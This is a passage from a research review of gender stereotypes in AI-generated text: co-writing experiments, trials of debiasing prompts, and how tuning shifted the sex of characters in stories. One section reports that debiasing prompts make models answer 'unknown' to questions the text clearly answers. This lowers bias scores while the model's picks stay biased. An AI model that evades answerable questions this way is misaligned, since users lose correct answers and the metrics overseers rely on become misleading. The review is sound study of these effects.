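The table shows women's share of the characters whose sex was clear from the story, calculated from the published ratios of men to women.

| Character | No suggestions | Model suggests a man | Model suggests a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 13% | 9% | 42% |
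| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |

Baumler and Daumé found that predictive text suggesting a man did not significantly change how often people wrote about men or women. Hossain and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that biased predictive text increased stereotyped content, but the number of stereotypical characters did not increase significantly.

The story experiment could easily have missed a small increase in stereotyping, because so few people wrote without suggestions. There was also little room for an increase, since the published ratios imply that only three of the presidents in the unassisted stories were women. Students who wrote career plans without AI stereotyped less heavily, which may be one reason a biased assistant could change the plans of students who used it.

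Suggesting a woman had a much larger effect, but women were still a minority of all three kinds of character. For doctors, the difference could be due to chance. Writers were more likely to reject a word that would make the character a woman than one that would make the character a man. Baumler and Daumé interpolate between the two kinds of suggestion to estimate that if a model suggested male and female detectives equally often, 25.5% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. Making a model's output even-handed may therefore change what people write with it less than it changes the output itself.

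These percentages measure characters' presence, not their roles. In some scenarios, stories written with suggestions portrayed female characters more positively but with less agency. When the model suggested a threatening female president, people wrote more benevolent female presidents than they did without suggestions. This could mean that they accepted a woman in the job only if she was kind, but they may simply have preferred pleasant presidents, since there were only 22 threatening presidents of either sex in 412 stories. None of the openings concerned childcare or supporting a family.

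### A biased model with unbiased suggestions

An earlier experiment found no transfer at all. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, studied 231 people who reviewed business plans in German. One group of 52 worked in a university class with simple writing tips. The researchers recruited the other 179 online and divided them into four groups, one with no help and three with suggested sentences from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. For each word in a review, the researchers calculated

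bias(word) = log [*P*(word | male) / *P*(word | female)]

where the two probabilities describe how often the word appears near words for men and near words for women. A positive score means that the word is more typical of text about men. The average was 0.065 without help, −0.099 with GPT-2, 0.115 with GPT-3 and −0.058 with GPT-3.5, and the differences could all be due to chance.

Wambsganss and colleagues found no significant bias in the suggested sentences either, so they suggest that there was no bias to transfer. The GPT-2 model that generated some of those sentences did have strongly biased word embeddings. Its effect size on the career and family version of the Word Embedding Association Test was 1.57, not far below the figure for web text. But a model can associate men with careers and still write an unbiased sentence about a company's pricing.

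This explanation is plausible, and Hossain and colleagues designed their experiment around it by first checking that their assistant's output was biased. The task may have mattered just as much, because everyone recruited online reviewed the same plan for a ski instruction business. Wambsganss and colleagues describe this subject as neutral and poorly suited to measuring gender bias. A review of a ski school's finances may not mention any women or men who could be stereotyped. The researchers used similar tests on the suggestions and the reviews, so they could have missed bias in both for the same reason.

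Averaging the scores can also hide stereotypes. If a review has "office" near "he", with a score of 0.7, and "children" near "she", with a score of −0.7, it fits the caregiver-provider stereotype, yet the two scores average to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence that the reviews were free of stereotypes, and it doesn't show that people resist biased suggestions.

The three experiments suggest that writers are most likely to pick up a stereotype when the assistant's text clearly contains it, the task gives them an opportunity to express it, and they would not have expressed it anyway. Longer suggestions may also influence writers more than single words do, but the sentences in the German experiment show that length alone is not enough.

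*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for how transfer happens. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the assistant's. A student who might have thought of engineering could similarly spend the session improving the assistant's suggestion of becoming a counsellor.

Writing with an assistant can also affect opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Baumler and Daumé suggest that stereotypes may be harder to change than opinions like these. The three experiments on gender measured people's text, so they cannot show whether anyone's beliefs changed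 about who should look after children or earn the money.

### People who read generated stories

Many people read generated text without writing anything themselves, including parents who read chatbot stories to their children. No published experiment appears to have tested whether stereotypes in such stories affect what children or parents believe. The closest study of families was about pictures. According to NC State's *How Parents and Kids Really Feel About AI-Generated Images in Children's Books* (2025), most parents would accept AI illustrations if a person had written the story and experts had reviewed the images. Parents and children worried about errors that might encourage unsafe behaviour, but the study did not examine what the pictures taught them.

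Experiments with adults have used short statements instead of stories. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content through Human Assessment*, asked Spanish speakers to judge biased statements from Google's autocomplete and unbiased facts written by people. Telling participants that AI had generated some of the material did not change how much they agreed with it. A general warning that a product uses AI may therefore do little to make readers sceptical, though labelling each biased statement might work better.

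*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments with 2,774 American adults. Politically conservative women judged a chatbot's stereotype about gender and mathematics to be more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, but conservative men and liberal women did not. An openly stated claim is easier to notice and reject than a pattern spread over many bedtime stories, so neither study shows how readers respond to stories in which a woman always gets up for the baby.

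Research on stories written by people gives indirect evidence about children. Block, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes*, read two short stories aloud to each of 336 children aged 6 to 11. In one version, boys who loved mathematics grew up to work with it and girls who loved reading grew up to work with books. A second version swapped the sexes, and a third was about swimming and tennis. The children then took a version of the Implicit Association Test. A positive score means a child linked mathematics with boys and reading with girls more readily than the reverse.

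The average score was 0.20 after the stereotyped stories, 0.10 after the sports stories and 0.02 after the swapped ones. The difference between the stereotyped and swapped stories is the stronger result, because the researchers randomly assigned children to those two groups. They tested the sports group a few months later, so the apparent increase from 0.10 to 0.20 is less certain. The stories had no significant effect on how strongly children associated mathematics with themselves.

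Generated stories about care and earning may have a similar effect, but these results cannot show how large it would be. Block and colleagues used stories in which every character fitted the pattern, whereas the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected had only 8.5% more agency words for sons than for daughters. Block and colleagues tested the children soon after the stories and did not measure how long the effect lasted. They cite research in which the effects of several brief interventions on adults' racial bias vanished within a day, and other research in which television programmes that countered stereotypes reduced children's racial bias for up to four weeks. It would take years to study whether generated stories influence who later takes parental leave or gives up a job.

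## Trials of debiasing prompts and of reasoning before answering

A debiasing prompt can be a single extra sentence in the request, so anyone who uses a chatbot can try one. The model then predicts each token from text that includes the instruction. Suppose a model gives "Emma" a 70% chance of being the parent who gets up for the baby. With "avoid gender stereotypes" at the top of the request, it might give her 45%. The instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the probability returns to 70% in the next request without it.

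No published trial appears to have counted who looks after the children and who earns the money in stories written by a model that was told to avoid gender stereotypes. Researchers have mostly tested debiasing prompts on multiple-choice questions and pronouns, which give only indirect evidence about these roles in stories.

### Asking a model not to stereotype

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. One test was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. A second version of each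 question adds the missing information.

The researchers added the sentence "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." In the largest model, this lowered the bias score on the unclear questions by 43%. The score fell by 84% when the model also wrote about how to avoid stereotyping before it answered. These figures cover nine kinds of bias, including age and religion. The instruction had less effect on gender bias, which was already low.

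Another test, which concerned gender alone, had the models choose "his", "her" or "their" in sentences such as one where a nurse tells a patient that a shift is about to end. Without an instruction, the models used female pronouns more for jobs that more women hold, with a correlation of about 0.6. With the instruction and the written reasoning, the correlation in the largest model fell to about zero, mainly because the model switched to "their".

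Neutral pronouns are a reasonable choice for a nurse whose sex is unknown, but in a story about a mother and a father, they don't determine which parent stays home with the baby.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest that models can follow these instructions because their training text includes people criticising stereotypes as well as people repeating them. Only models with at least 22 billion parameters responded to the instruction in the pronoun test. Much smaller models have since responded to similar instructions, so this threshold probably applies only to the models of that time.

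### Fairer answers or more evasive ones

A model can also lower its bias score by declining to answer. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested three kinds of debiasing prompt on BBQ, again across many kinds of bias. One asked the model to reconsider its first answer, another added a short phrase to the prompt, and the third used the reasoning method from Ganguli and colleagues. The table shows some of the largest effects.

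| Model and prompt | Unclear questions, correctly answered "unknown" | Clear questions, answered correctly | Clear questions, wrongly answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no debiasing | 79% | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning about bias | 98% | 71% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B, no debiasing | 36% | 77% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B, added phrase | 90% | 17% | 77% |

Both models became better at recognising when the text gave no answer, but they also said "unknown" far more often when the text did give one. The usual bias score hides this cost. For unclear questions, it is

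bias score = (1 − share answered "unknown") × lean

where the lean measures how strongly the model favours the stereotype when it does name a person. If the lean stays at 0.2 while the share of "unknown" answers rises from 80% to 95%, the score falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The score is then 75% lower, although the model is just as biased whenever it picks someone.

Yang and colleagues also removed the "unknown" option. This version is more relevant to stories, which usually have to show somebody getting up for the baby. Without a debiasing prompt, Mistral picked the stereotyped person for 57% of the unclear questions and the other person for 42%. With the reasoning prompt, the figures were 49% and 48%. The prompt therefore nearly removed Mistral's preference for the stereotyped person even when it couldn't answer "unknown". But Mistral's accuracy on the clear questions fell from 88% to 66%.

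The prompts also harmed performance on StereoSet, which measures stereotypes and checks whether a model prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one. In the part where the model chooses a follow-up sentence, Mistral's relevance score fell from 73 to 65 with the reasoning prompt and to 47 with the added phrase.

The models may have become evasive because they were poor at recognising bias. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat whether answers were biased, it classified more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. A model that treats any mention of a social group as a sign of bias will avoid choosing an answer even when the facts are clear. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that language models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of feedback when correcting themselves.

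### Plain instructions and counterexamples

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) mainly studied gender bias. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked the model which worker the pronoun referred to. In half the sentences, the grammar allows either answer.

The bias score is based on how often the model chose the worker from each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was male and when it was female. If it chose the nurse in 80% of sentences with "she" and 50% of those with "he", the difference for nurses would be 30 points. The score is the average size of these differences, so zero is ideal.

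The researchers tried 11 plain wordings, such as telling the model to promote gender equality, and reported the most effective one. They also tested a method that replaces words with neutral placeholders, then asks the model again with the original words. Finally, they put statements that reverse the stereotype before the question, for example that all or most flutists are men and all or most drummers are women.

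| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 9.9 | 28.2 |
| Plain instruction | 25.8 | 11.8 | 29.7 |
| Neutral placeholders | 5.7 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| "Most" statements | 9.3 | 18.1 | 12.3 |
| "All" statements | 18.1 | 29.0 | 15.5 |

The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the fourth model, because its published results without debiasing are all identical to those of Llama 3 8B, probably due to a copying error.

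The plain instruction made little difference to Llama 3 8B and slightly increased bias in Llama 3 70B and Falcon. Neutral placeholders worked best in both Llama models. With placeholders, accuracy on the sentences with only one correct answer barely changed for Llama 3 70B but fell from 93% to 77% for Falcon. GPT-4 rated the fluency and coherence of answers at 4.60 out of 5 with placeholders and 4.74 without debiasing.

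Sivakumar and colleagues tested irrelevant statements, such as that all people are alive, to check whether any extra sentence had the same effect as the reversed stereotypes. These statements left the bias score at about 29, so the content of the reversed stereotypes mattered.

Adding unrelated counterexamples to gender stereotypes to a prompt can increase bias. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Search and Refinement*, tested prompts containing statements such as "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist." Austin sometimes appeared in answers to questions unrelated to gender, including one about credit cards. In Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B, the statements also increased bias on BBQ questions about gender when the text gave the right answer. The researchers think the statements shifted the models' attention from the content of the question to gender.

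### Instructions and examples found by computer

Xu and colleagues developed an alternative called FaIRMaker, which writes a different instruction for each request. They began with about 8,000 gender-related conversations, each with a better and a worse reply. A program changed one token at a time to find strings of tokens that made a version of Llama 2 more likely to produce the better reply and less likely to produce the worse one. Another model checked which strings improved answers to new questions.

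The surviving strings were mostly gibberish, so the researchers had ChatGPT turn them into readable instructions suited to particular requests. They then trained a small Llama model to do this on its own. For each user request, this model takes about 1.5 seconds to write an instruction for the main chatbot.

The table shows bias on the BBQ gender questions whose text contains the answer. Zero is ideal.

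| Model | No debiasing | Plain instruction | Counterexample | FaIRMaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Alpaca | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2.23 | 0.66 | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.64 | 5.04 | 4.62 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.21 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 0.69 |

FaIRMaker reduced bias in all four models, by 37% to 71%. Xu and colleagues say it cut bias by at least half, but on these questions the reduction was smaller than that in the two Qwen models. On the unclear questions, bias fell by 53% to 72%. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a plain instruction reduced bias almost as much as FaIRMaker, so FaIRMaker is worth the added complexity only for some models.

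The quality of ordinary answers fell little, if at all. On three sets of general requests, GPT-4's ratings of the answers fell by at most 0.05 points out of 5, and they often rose for the weaker models. These ratings don't measure how often a model avoided a question it could have answered, which was the problem Yang and colleagues found.

In *DR.GAP*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted models with a worked example instead of an instruction. Each example began with a question that the target model got wrong in a stereotyped way but GPT-4 got right. GPT-4 explained the answer, checked the explanation, removed any step that relied on an unsupported assumption about gender, and refined the wording three times. The researchers then chose the example that gave the lowest bias on practice questions and put it before every new question. Two of these researchers also worked on FaIRMaker, so the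 two trials are not fully independent.

One sentence in the DR.GAP paper describes a mechanic who repairs a housekeeper's car, and then "he" or "she" issues a receipt. A model using ordinary reasoning justified its answer by the typical gender of people in that job. The reasoning from DR.GAP instead identified the person who issued the receipt as the one who had fixed the car.

The worked examples reduced bias in all six models, by an average of 33% to 61% across four pronoun tests. On WinoBias, they lowered Llama 3 8B's bias score from 44.8 to 25.4 and GPT-4o's from 40.4 to 28.6. The instruction and reasoning from Ganguli and colleagues did about as well on this test, lowering Llama's score to 26.6 and GPT-4o's to 30.1. The worked examples had a clearer advantage on some of the other tests.

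Qiu and colleagues also checked whether an example from one test would reduce bias on another. When they moved examples among three tests of pronouns and question answering, bias still fell by 18% to 45%. None of the tests involved writing a story, though, and inventing what a person does is a very different task from choosing whom a pronoun refers to.

The effect on accuracy in general benchmarks varied. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.1% to 62.7%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 64.6% to 58.8%. But Llama2-Alpaca's MMLU accuracy rose from 32.9% to 37.5%, perhaps because a worked example helps a weaker model follow the instructions.

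### Reasoning without a debiasing instruction

Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning reduces stereotyping when the prompt doesn't mention bias. They used Bai and colleagues' word association test, on which a score of 1 is fully stereotyped and 0 is balanced. The tests covered 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and they ran each test 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

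| Models | All stereotypes, no reasoning | All stereotypes, reasoning | Career and family, no reasoning | Career and family, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 | 0.995 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 | 0.989 | 0.225 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.813 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.508 | 0.465 |

Claude gave almost every career word to the man and almost every family word to the woman when it answered without reasoning, but divided both lists nearly evenly when it reasoned first. Averaged over the four rows, the career and family score fell from 0.826 to 0.352. Only the stereotype linking Black people with guilt showed a clearer effect. The changes in Gemini and Llama were too small to distinguish from chance, both on the career and family stereotype and on average across all 15 stereotypes.

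The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with reasoning, so differences in training may explain some or all of the change.

Llama had no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to its prompt. But in the same prompt they also instructed it not to include any additional text in its response. If Llama followed that instruction, it wrote no reasoning, so its result is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help. Gemini had a reasoning setting and still hardly changed, which is better evidence that reasoning doesn't always reduce the stereotype.

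A second experiment used words with no connection to social groups. People rate "restore" and "cause" as neutral, but "restore" tends to appear near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones. The models had learned these associations, and reasoning did not significantly weaken them. Apsel and Jones therefore suggest that reasoning may lead some models to apply the values they learned in safety training, rather than suppressing word associations in general.

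If so, the effect may depend on whether the model recognises that a task involves stereotypes. A list that mixes "salary" and "wedding" and offers only the names Ben and Julia is an obvious clue. Claude's near-zero score doesn't show that its stories would be equally balanced, because a request for a bedtime story about a dragon gives no such clue.

Reasoning can also introduce a stereotype. In *Bias after Prompting*, asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step increased its bias score on WinoBias from 27.8 to 34.4, although Sivakumar and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning as reducing bias. Qiu and colleagues examined 500 examples of reasoning and found that 31% relied on a stereotype or a biased guess, compared with 16% of the reasoning produced with DR.GAP. The bias usually entered in the middle, where the model filled in information that the sentence had left out.

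Reasoning therefore seems to help when something directs it towards fairness. The prompt did this in the experiments by Ganguli and colleagues, and training may have done it in Claude. Without such direction, a model's reasoning may just justify the stereotyped answer.

### Vague and specific wording

Ganguli and colleagues also tried an instruction much more specific than "avoid stereotypes". For each occupation, they told the model what percentage of the time to use female pronouns, based on women's actual share of the job. The largest model's pronouns then matched the employment figures almost perfectly. Precise wording can thus make a model follow either real-world statistics or an equal split, but someone has to choose the standard first, since "avoid stereotypes" doesn't specify one.

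More detailed prompts don't always reduce bias. *Thinking Fair and Slow* (2024) found that explaining to the model why bias was a problem worked best, followed by asking it to revise its answer, then by a simple instruction at the start. But when Sivakumar and colleagues drew on this research to combine an opening instruction with a request to revise, Llama 3 8B's bias score rose slightly, from 27.8 to about 28.5. Given one version of the prompt, Llama 3 70B rewrote the sentences instead of answering the questions.

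*Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) compares vague and specific wording, though in spoken voices rather than written text. One prompt was a request for attention to diversity, another was a reminder that the occupation could be male or female, and a third was a statement that people of any gender could do the job. The third had a stronger effect in one model, but none worked well enough across the models. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, note that debiasing prompts depend on how well a model follows instructions, and that complicated prompts can distract it from the evidence in the question.

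Stories are also difficult to correct by prompting because the stereotype is a pattern across many stories, and a model normally writes each one without access to the others. An instruction to give women and men equal roles on average does not determine who stays home in any one story. A user can specify that the father is on parental leave, which will usually work, but then the user has assigned the role, and the model's tendency remains for the next request.

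### Overcorrection

A prompt can also overcorrect a model and give it the opposite bias. In Llama 3 70B, the statements that "all" workers in an occupation were of the less usual sex raised the WinoBias score from 9.9 to 29.0, and the model started to associate most occupations with the other sex. Its accuracy on unambiguous sentences that fitted the usual stereotype fell from 99% to 83%. The same statements also reversed the bias in Llama 3 8B, which was more biased to begin with, but there they reduced its size.

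Ganguli and colleagues found overcorrection even though the prompt contained no reversed stereotypes. They asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and told them to ignore race and gender. After a small amount of preference training, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting a Black student than an otherwise identical white student. After much more training, it was 10 points more likely to recommend admitting the Black student under the same instruction.

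Reasoning can also overcorrect. On Apsel and Jones's test of power, which used words such as "dominant" and "submissive", Claude scored 0.703 without reasoning and −0.247 with it. The negative score means that Claude gave the powerful words to women more often than to men.

Overcorrection in stories could be much worse if the software always picks the most likely word instead of drawing at random. In the invented example at the start of this section, the instruction lowers Emma's chance of getting up for the baby from 70% to 45%. With random draws, she gets up in about 45 of 100 stories under the instruction, which is close to equal. If the software always picks the most likely word, she gets up in all 100 stories without the instruction and in none with it.

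### How far these results apply to stories

Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, come closest to a trial with stories. They created 1,440 prompts, each with a picture, that ask a model to describe a man and a woman and write a story about them. The pairs include couples, colleagues, and consultants with their clients. The researchers also tested two ways of reducing bias as the model writes, one of them a prompt asking for fairness.

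Their measures cover characters' warmth, emotions and social status, and who the main character is. None records who does the childcare or earns the money, so even a large improvement would not show whether the caregiver-provider stereotype had weakened. Without any debiasing, five of the six models gave women a larger share of warm traits, but all six made women the main character more often. Prompting a model to make women more prominent would therefore not address the part of the stereotype that remains in these stories, which is the association of women with warmth.

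Xu and Wang also found larger gender differences in warmth when a man and a woman appeared together than when each appeared alone. Testing a prompt on single characters could therefore overstate how well it would work in stories about couples.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B wrote nearly equal career plans, which provides some evidence from longer text. But the model always received an instruction about gender, so nobody knows how much of this equality came from telling it to ignore stereotypes. Masoudian and colleagues changed the wording of story requests but measured only how often each sex appeared.

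Success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a prompt reduces stereotypes in generated text. Lan and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 model had a bias score of only 0.14 on BBQ's ambiguous gender questions, where zero is ideal. Yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 67.5% of StereoSet's gender items, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. A prompt could similarly bring a BBQ score down to zero without removing the associations that influence a story.

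In the trials, Mistral's forced choices became more balanced and several models changed how they interpreted pronouns, so a debiasing prompt would probably change the roles in some models' stories. The size of the change would vary between models. Some stories might leave out one parent or never mention work, which would avoid the issue, and others might put every father at home.

If an instruction reduced the share of stories with the mother at home from 75% to 60%, a test with only about 300 stories, half of them written with the instruction, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Readers who didn't know which prompt had produced each story could record who did the childcare, housework and paid work, counting women and men separately.

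## What general instruction tuning and preference training have changed

Developers use instruction tuning and preference training mainly to make chatbots helpful and safe, not to correct particular stereotypes, but chatbots trained this way write about work differently from older models. In Lucy and Bamman's audit, GPT-3 wrote more male characters than female ones. When researchers ask recent chatbots for a story about someone with a given job, the character is usually a woman.

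### More women in stories about work

Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had GPT-3.5 write 27 stories for each of 66 jobs, about a day in the life of someone with that job. According to earlier ratings, people associate half of these jobs with women and half with men. The main character was a woman in 1,171 stories and a man in 609.

In 28 of the 33 jobs that people associate with women, GPT-3.5 wrote no male characters. Women also made up at least 80% of the doctors, dentists, lawyers and research scientists, although people associate these jobs with men. Bankers, chefs and pilots were split almost evenly between women and men. Butchers, carpenters and computer programmers were men more often than people's ratings of those jobs would suggest.

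Four other models showed a similar mixture in *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024). At most 5% of their nurses, receptionists and cashiers were men, while men usually made up 95% to 100% of their butchers, farmers and firefighters. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's output, only 1% of software engineers and 6% of chief executives were men, compared with 80% and 69% in US labour statistics.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, tested more jobs and more models. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B, to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 jobs. Each model wrote 75 openings per job, in a new conversation each time so that earlier stories could not influence later ones. A program inferred the main character's sex from the name, and its labels matched human labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked.

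Women made up between about 65% and just over 80% of all characters, depending on the model. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, while men reached that share in only five. Women also outnumbered men in jobs that people see as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer.

### How the order of jobs can stay the same

Chen and colleagues compared the stories with US labour statistics on the share of men in each job, and with ratings published in 2003 of how strongly people associate each job with men. They used one measure for the order of the jobs and another for the overall number of men, and the two can give different impressions.

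| Job (invented figures) | Men in the workforce | Men in stories, set A | Men in stories, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanny | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Accountant | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Plumber | 90% | 70% | 60% |

Kendall's tau, written *τ*, measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

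Three jobs make three pairs. In set A, nannies are still the least likely to be men and plumbers the most likely, so all three pairs keep their order and *τ* is (3 − 0) / 3 = 1, the highest possible value. If accountants were men less often than nannies, one pair would change order and *τ* would fall to (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

The mean deviation is the average difference between the share of men in the stories and their share in the workforce. For set A it is

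(−10 − 30 − 20) / 3 = −20 percentage points

Every job in set A now has fewer men, but the order of the jobs has not changed. Chen and colleagues found this pattern, in a less perfect form, in all ten models. The table shows four of the models, including those with the highest and lowest values of each measure.

| Model | *τ* with people's ratings | *τ* with the workforce | Mean deviation from the workforce |
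|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.66 | −14 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 | −19 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.34 | −18 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.64 | 0.56 | −29 points |

In every model, the order of jobs matched people's ratings better than it matched the workforce. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, also found that models' choices of occupation fit people's perceptions better than official statistics. Garg and colleagues found the same in word embeddings, so this pattern seems to have persisted through the newer kinds of training.

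However, the difference between the two comparisons is small. If no jobs are tied, two rankings with a *τ* of 0.57 put 78% of job pairs in the same order, compared with 77% for a *τ* of 0.54. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers matched the lists. For example, the labour statistics give one figure for "writers and authors", while the ratings list writers and authors separately. Coarser figures could make the workforce ranking look like a poorer match. Nine of the ten models also come from Google or OpenAI, so they are not ten independent tests.

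Set B also has a Kendall's tau (*τ*) of 1, although its shares of men are all fairly close to half. A high *τ* means that the order of the jobs has survived, but the stereotype could still have become much weaker. To tell set A from set B, researchers also need to know how far apart the jobs' shares of men are.

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, provide that information for GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium. They collected more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 jobs. In the median job, the more common sex accounted for all of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini. These models therefore did not bring most jobs close to an even split, as in set B. They usually settled on one sex for each job.

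In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the model favored the sex that is less common in the real workforce. In 20 of those, it made most of the workers women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they were the majority of chefs in all four models. The average shift is less certain because the paper's estimates conflict. For a typical job, separate calculations for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral put women's share 7 to 11 percentage points above the workforce figure, but a calculation that pooled all four models put it 6 points below.

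### Whether later training caused the shift

Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning and preference training produced the surplus of women, perhaps because developers wanted to correct an older bias. As evidence, they compare GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, which had neither kind of training. Men were the main characters in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories.

GPT-2 XL is a poor control, though. OpenAI released it in 2019, and it is far smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on older text and much less of it. Any of these differences could have affected the characters' sex. As a base model, GPT-2 XL may also have responded differently to the request. A better test compares the same model before and after its later training.

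Gadhia compared the base version of OLMo 3 7B with the versions that followed instruction tuning, preference training and a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each version wrote 2,400 short narratives about people in 15 jobs, from prompts that left the person's sex open.

The odds ratio compares the odds of a female character in a later version with the odds in the base model. The last column converts each ratio into the percentage of characters who would be women in a hypothetical job for which the base model makes half the characters women.

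| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the base model gives 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After the last stage | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

All three later versions wrote clearly more women than the base model did. Their intervals overlap so much that the further increases after instruction tuning could be due to chance.

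Later training can't explain the whole surplus of women in OLMo 3's text, however. Gadhia checked 84 jobs, and in nearly all of them the base model already made the worker a woman more often than US labour statistics would suggest. The older OLMo 7B base model, which Thaler and colleagues tested, wrote far fewer women. The two experiments used different prompts, but pretraining may also have changed between the two generations. Newer training data may contain more text by earlier chatbots, for example, but neither study tested this.

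Thaler and colleagues also examined two later versions of OLMo 7B. Among answers that mentioned only one sex, they compared the share mentioning women with women's share in Dolma, the pretraining data. Averaged across groups of jobs, women's share was 9 percentage points lower than in Dolma for the base model, 11 points higher after instruction tuning, and 27 points higher after both instruction tuning and preference training.

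The change from the base model to the first tuned version is hard to interpret in both experiments, because the prompts changed too. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model unfinished sentences but asked the tuned versions to describe a particular person. A request for a description may produce more women than an unfinished sentence does, even with no difference in training. Gadhia's prompts also differed between the base and tuned versions, though their wording was more similar.

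The second step avoids this problem because both tuned versions of OLMo 7B received the same prompts. The rise from 11 to 27 points is therefore good evidence that preference training increased the number of women in this model's output. It supports Chen and colleagues' explanation better than their own comparison with GPT-2 XL does.

The tuning data has no obvious surplus of women that the models could have copied. In the examples used to instruction-tune OLMo 7B, 61% of the gendered words near job titles were male. In the examples for OLMo 3, words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men overall, but most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men.

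Preference training can lead a model to include more women in its text even when the preference data contains more men, because the model learns from how preferred answers differ from rejected ones. In OLMo 7B's preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. A model that learned to write more like the preferred answers and less like the rejected ones would include more women. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the pairs and retraining the model.

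Other comparisons of base and tuned models seem to disagree about whether tuning reduces bias. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022), whose later version covers Llama 3 and Gemma 2, reports that tuned models usually gave female-dominated jobs to women more often than their base versions did, though the trend was less clear for male-dominated jobs. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) reports that tuned models recommended a more balanced range of jobs to women and men. However, its base models made about a tenth as many recommendations, and this small sample may have exaggerated the difference between the jobs they recommended to women and to men.

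Both results could be correct, because a general shift towards women brings engineering closer to an even split but moves nursing further from one. In the tests by Thaler and colleagues, the average skew, which is 0 for an even split, fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.21 after instruction tuning. It then rose to 0.25 after preference training, as women became a large majority in more jobs.

### Animal stories with almost no female characters

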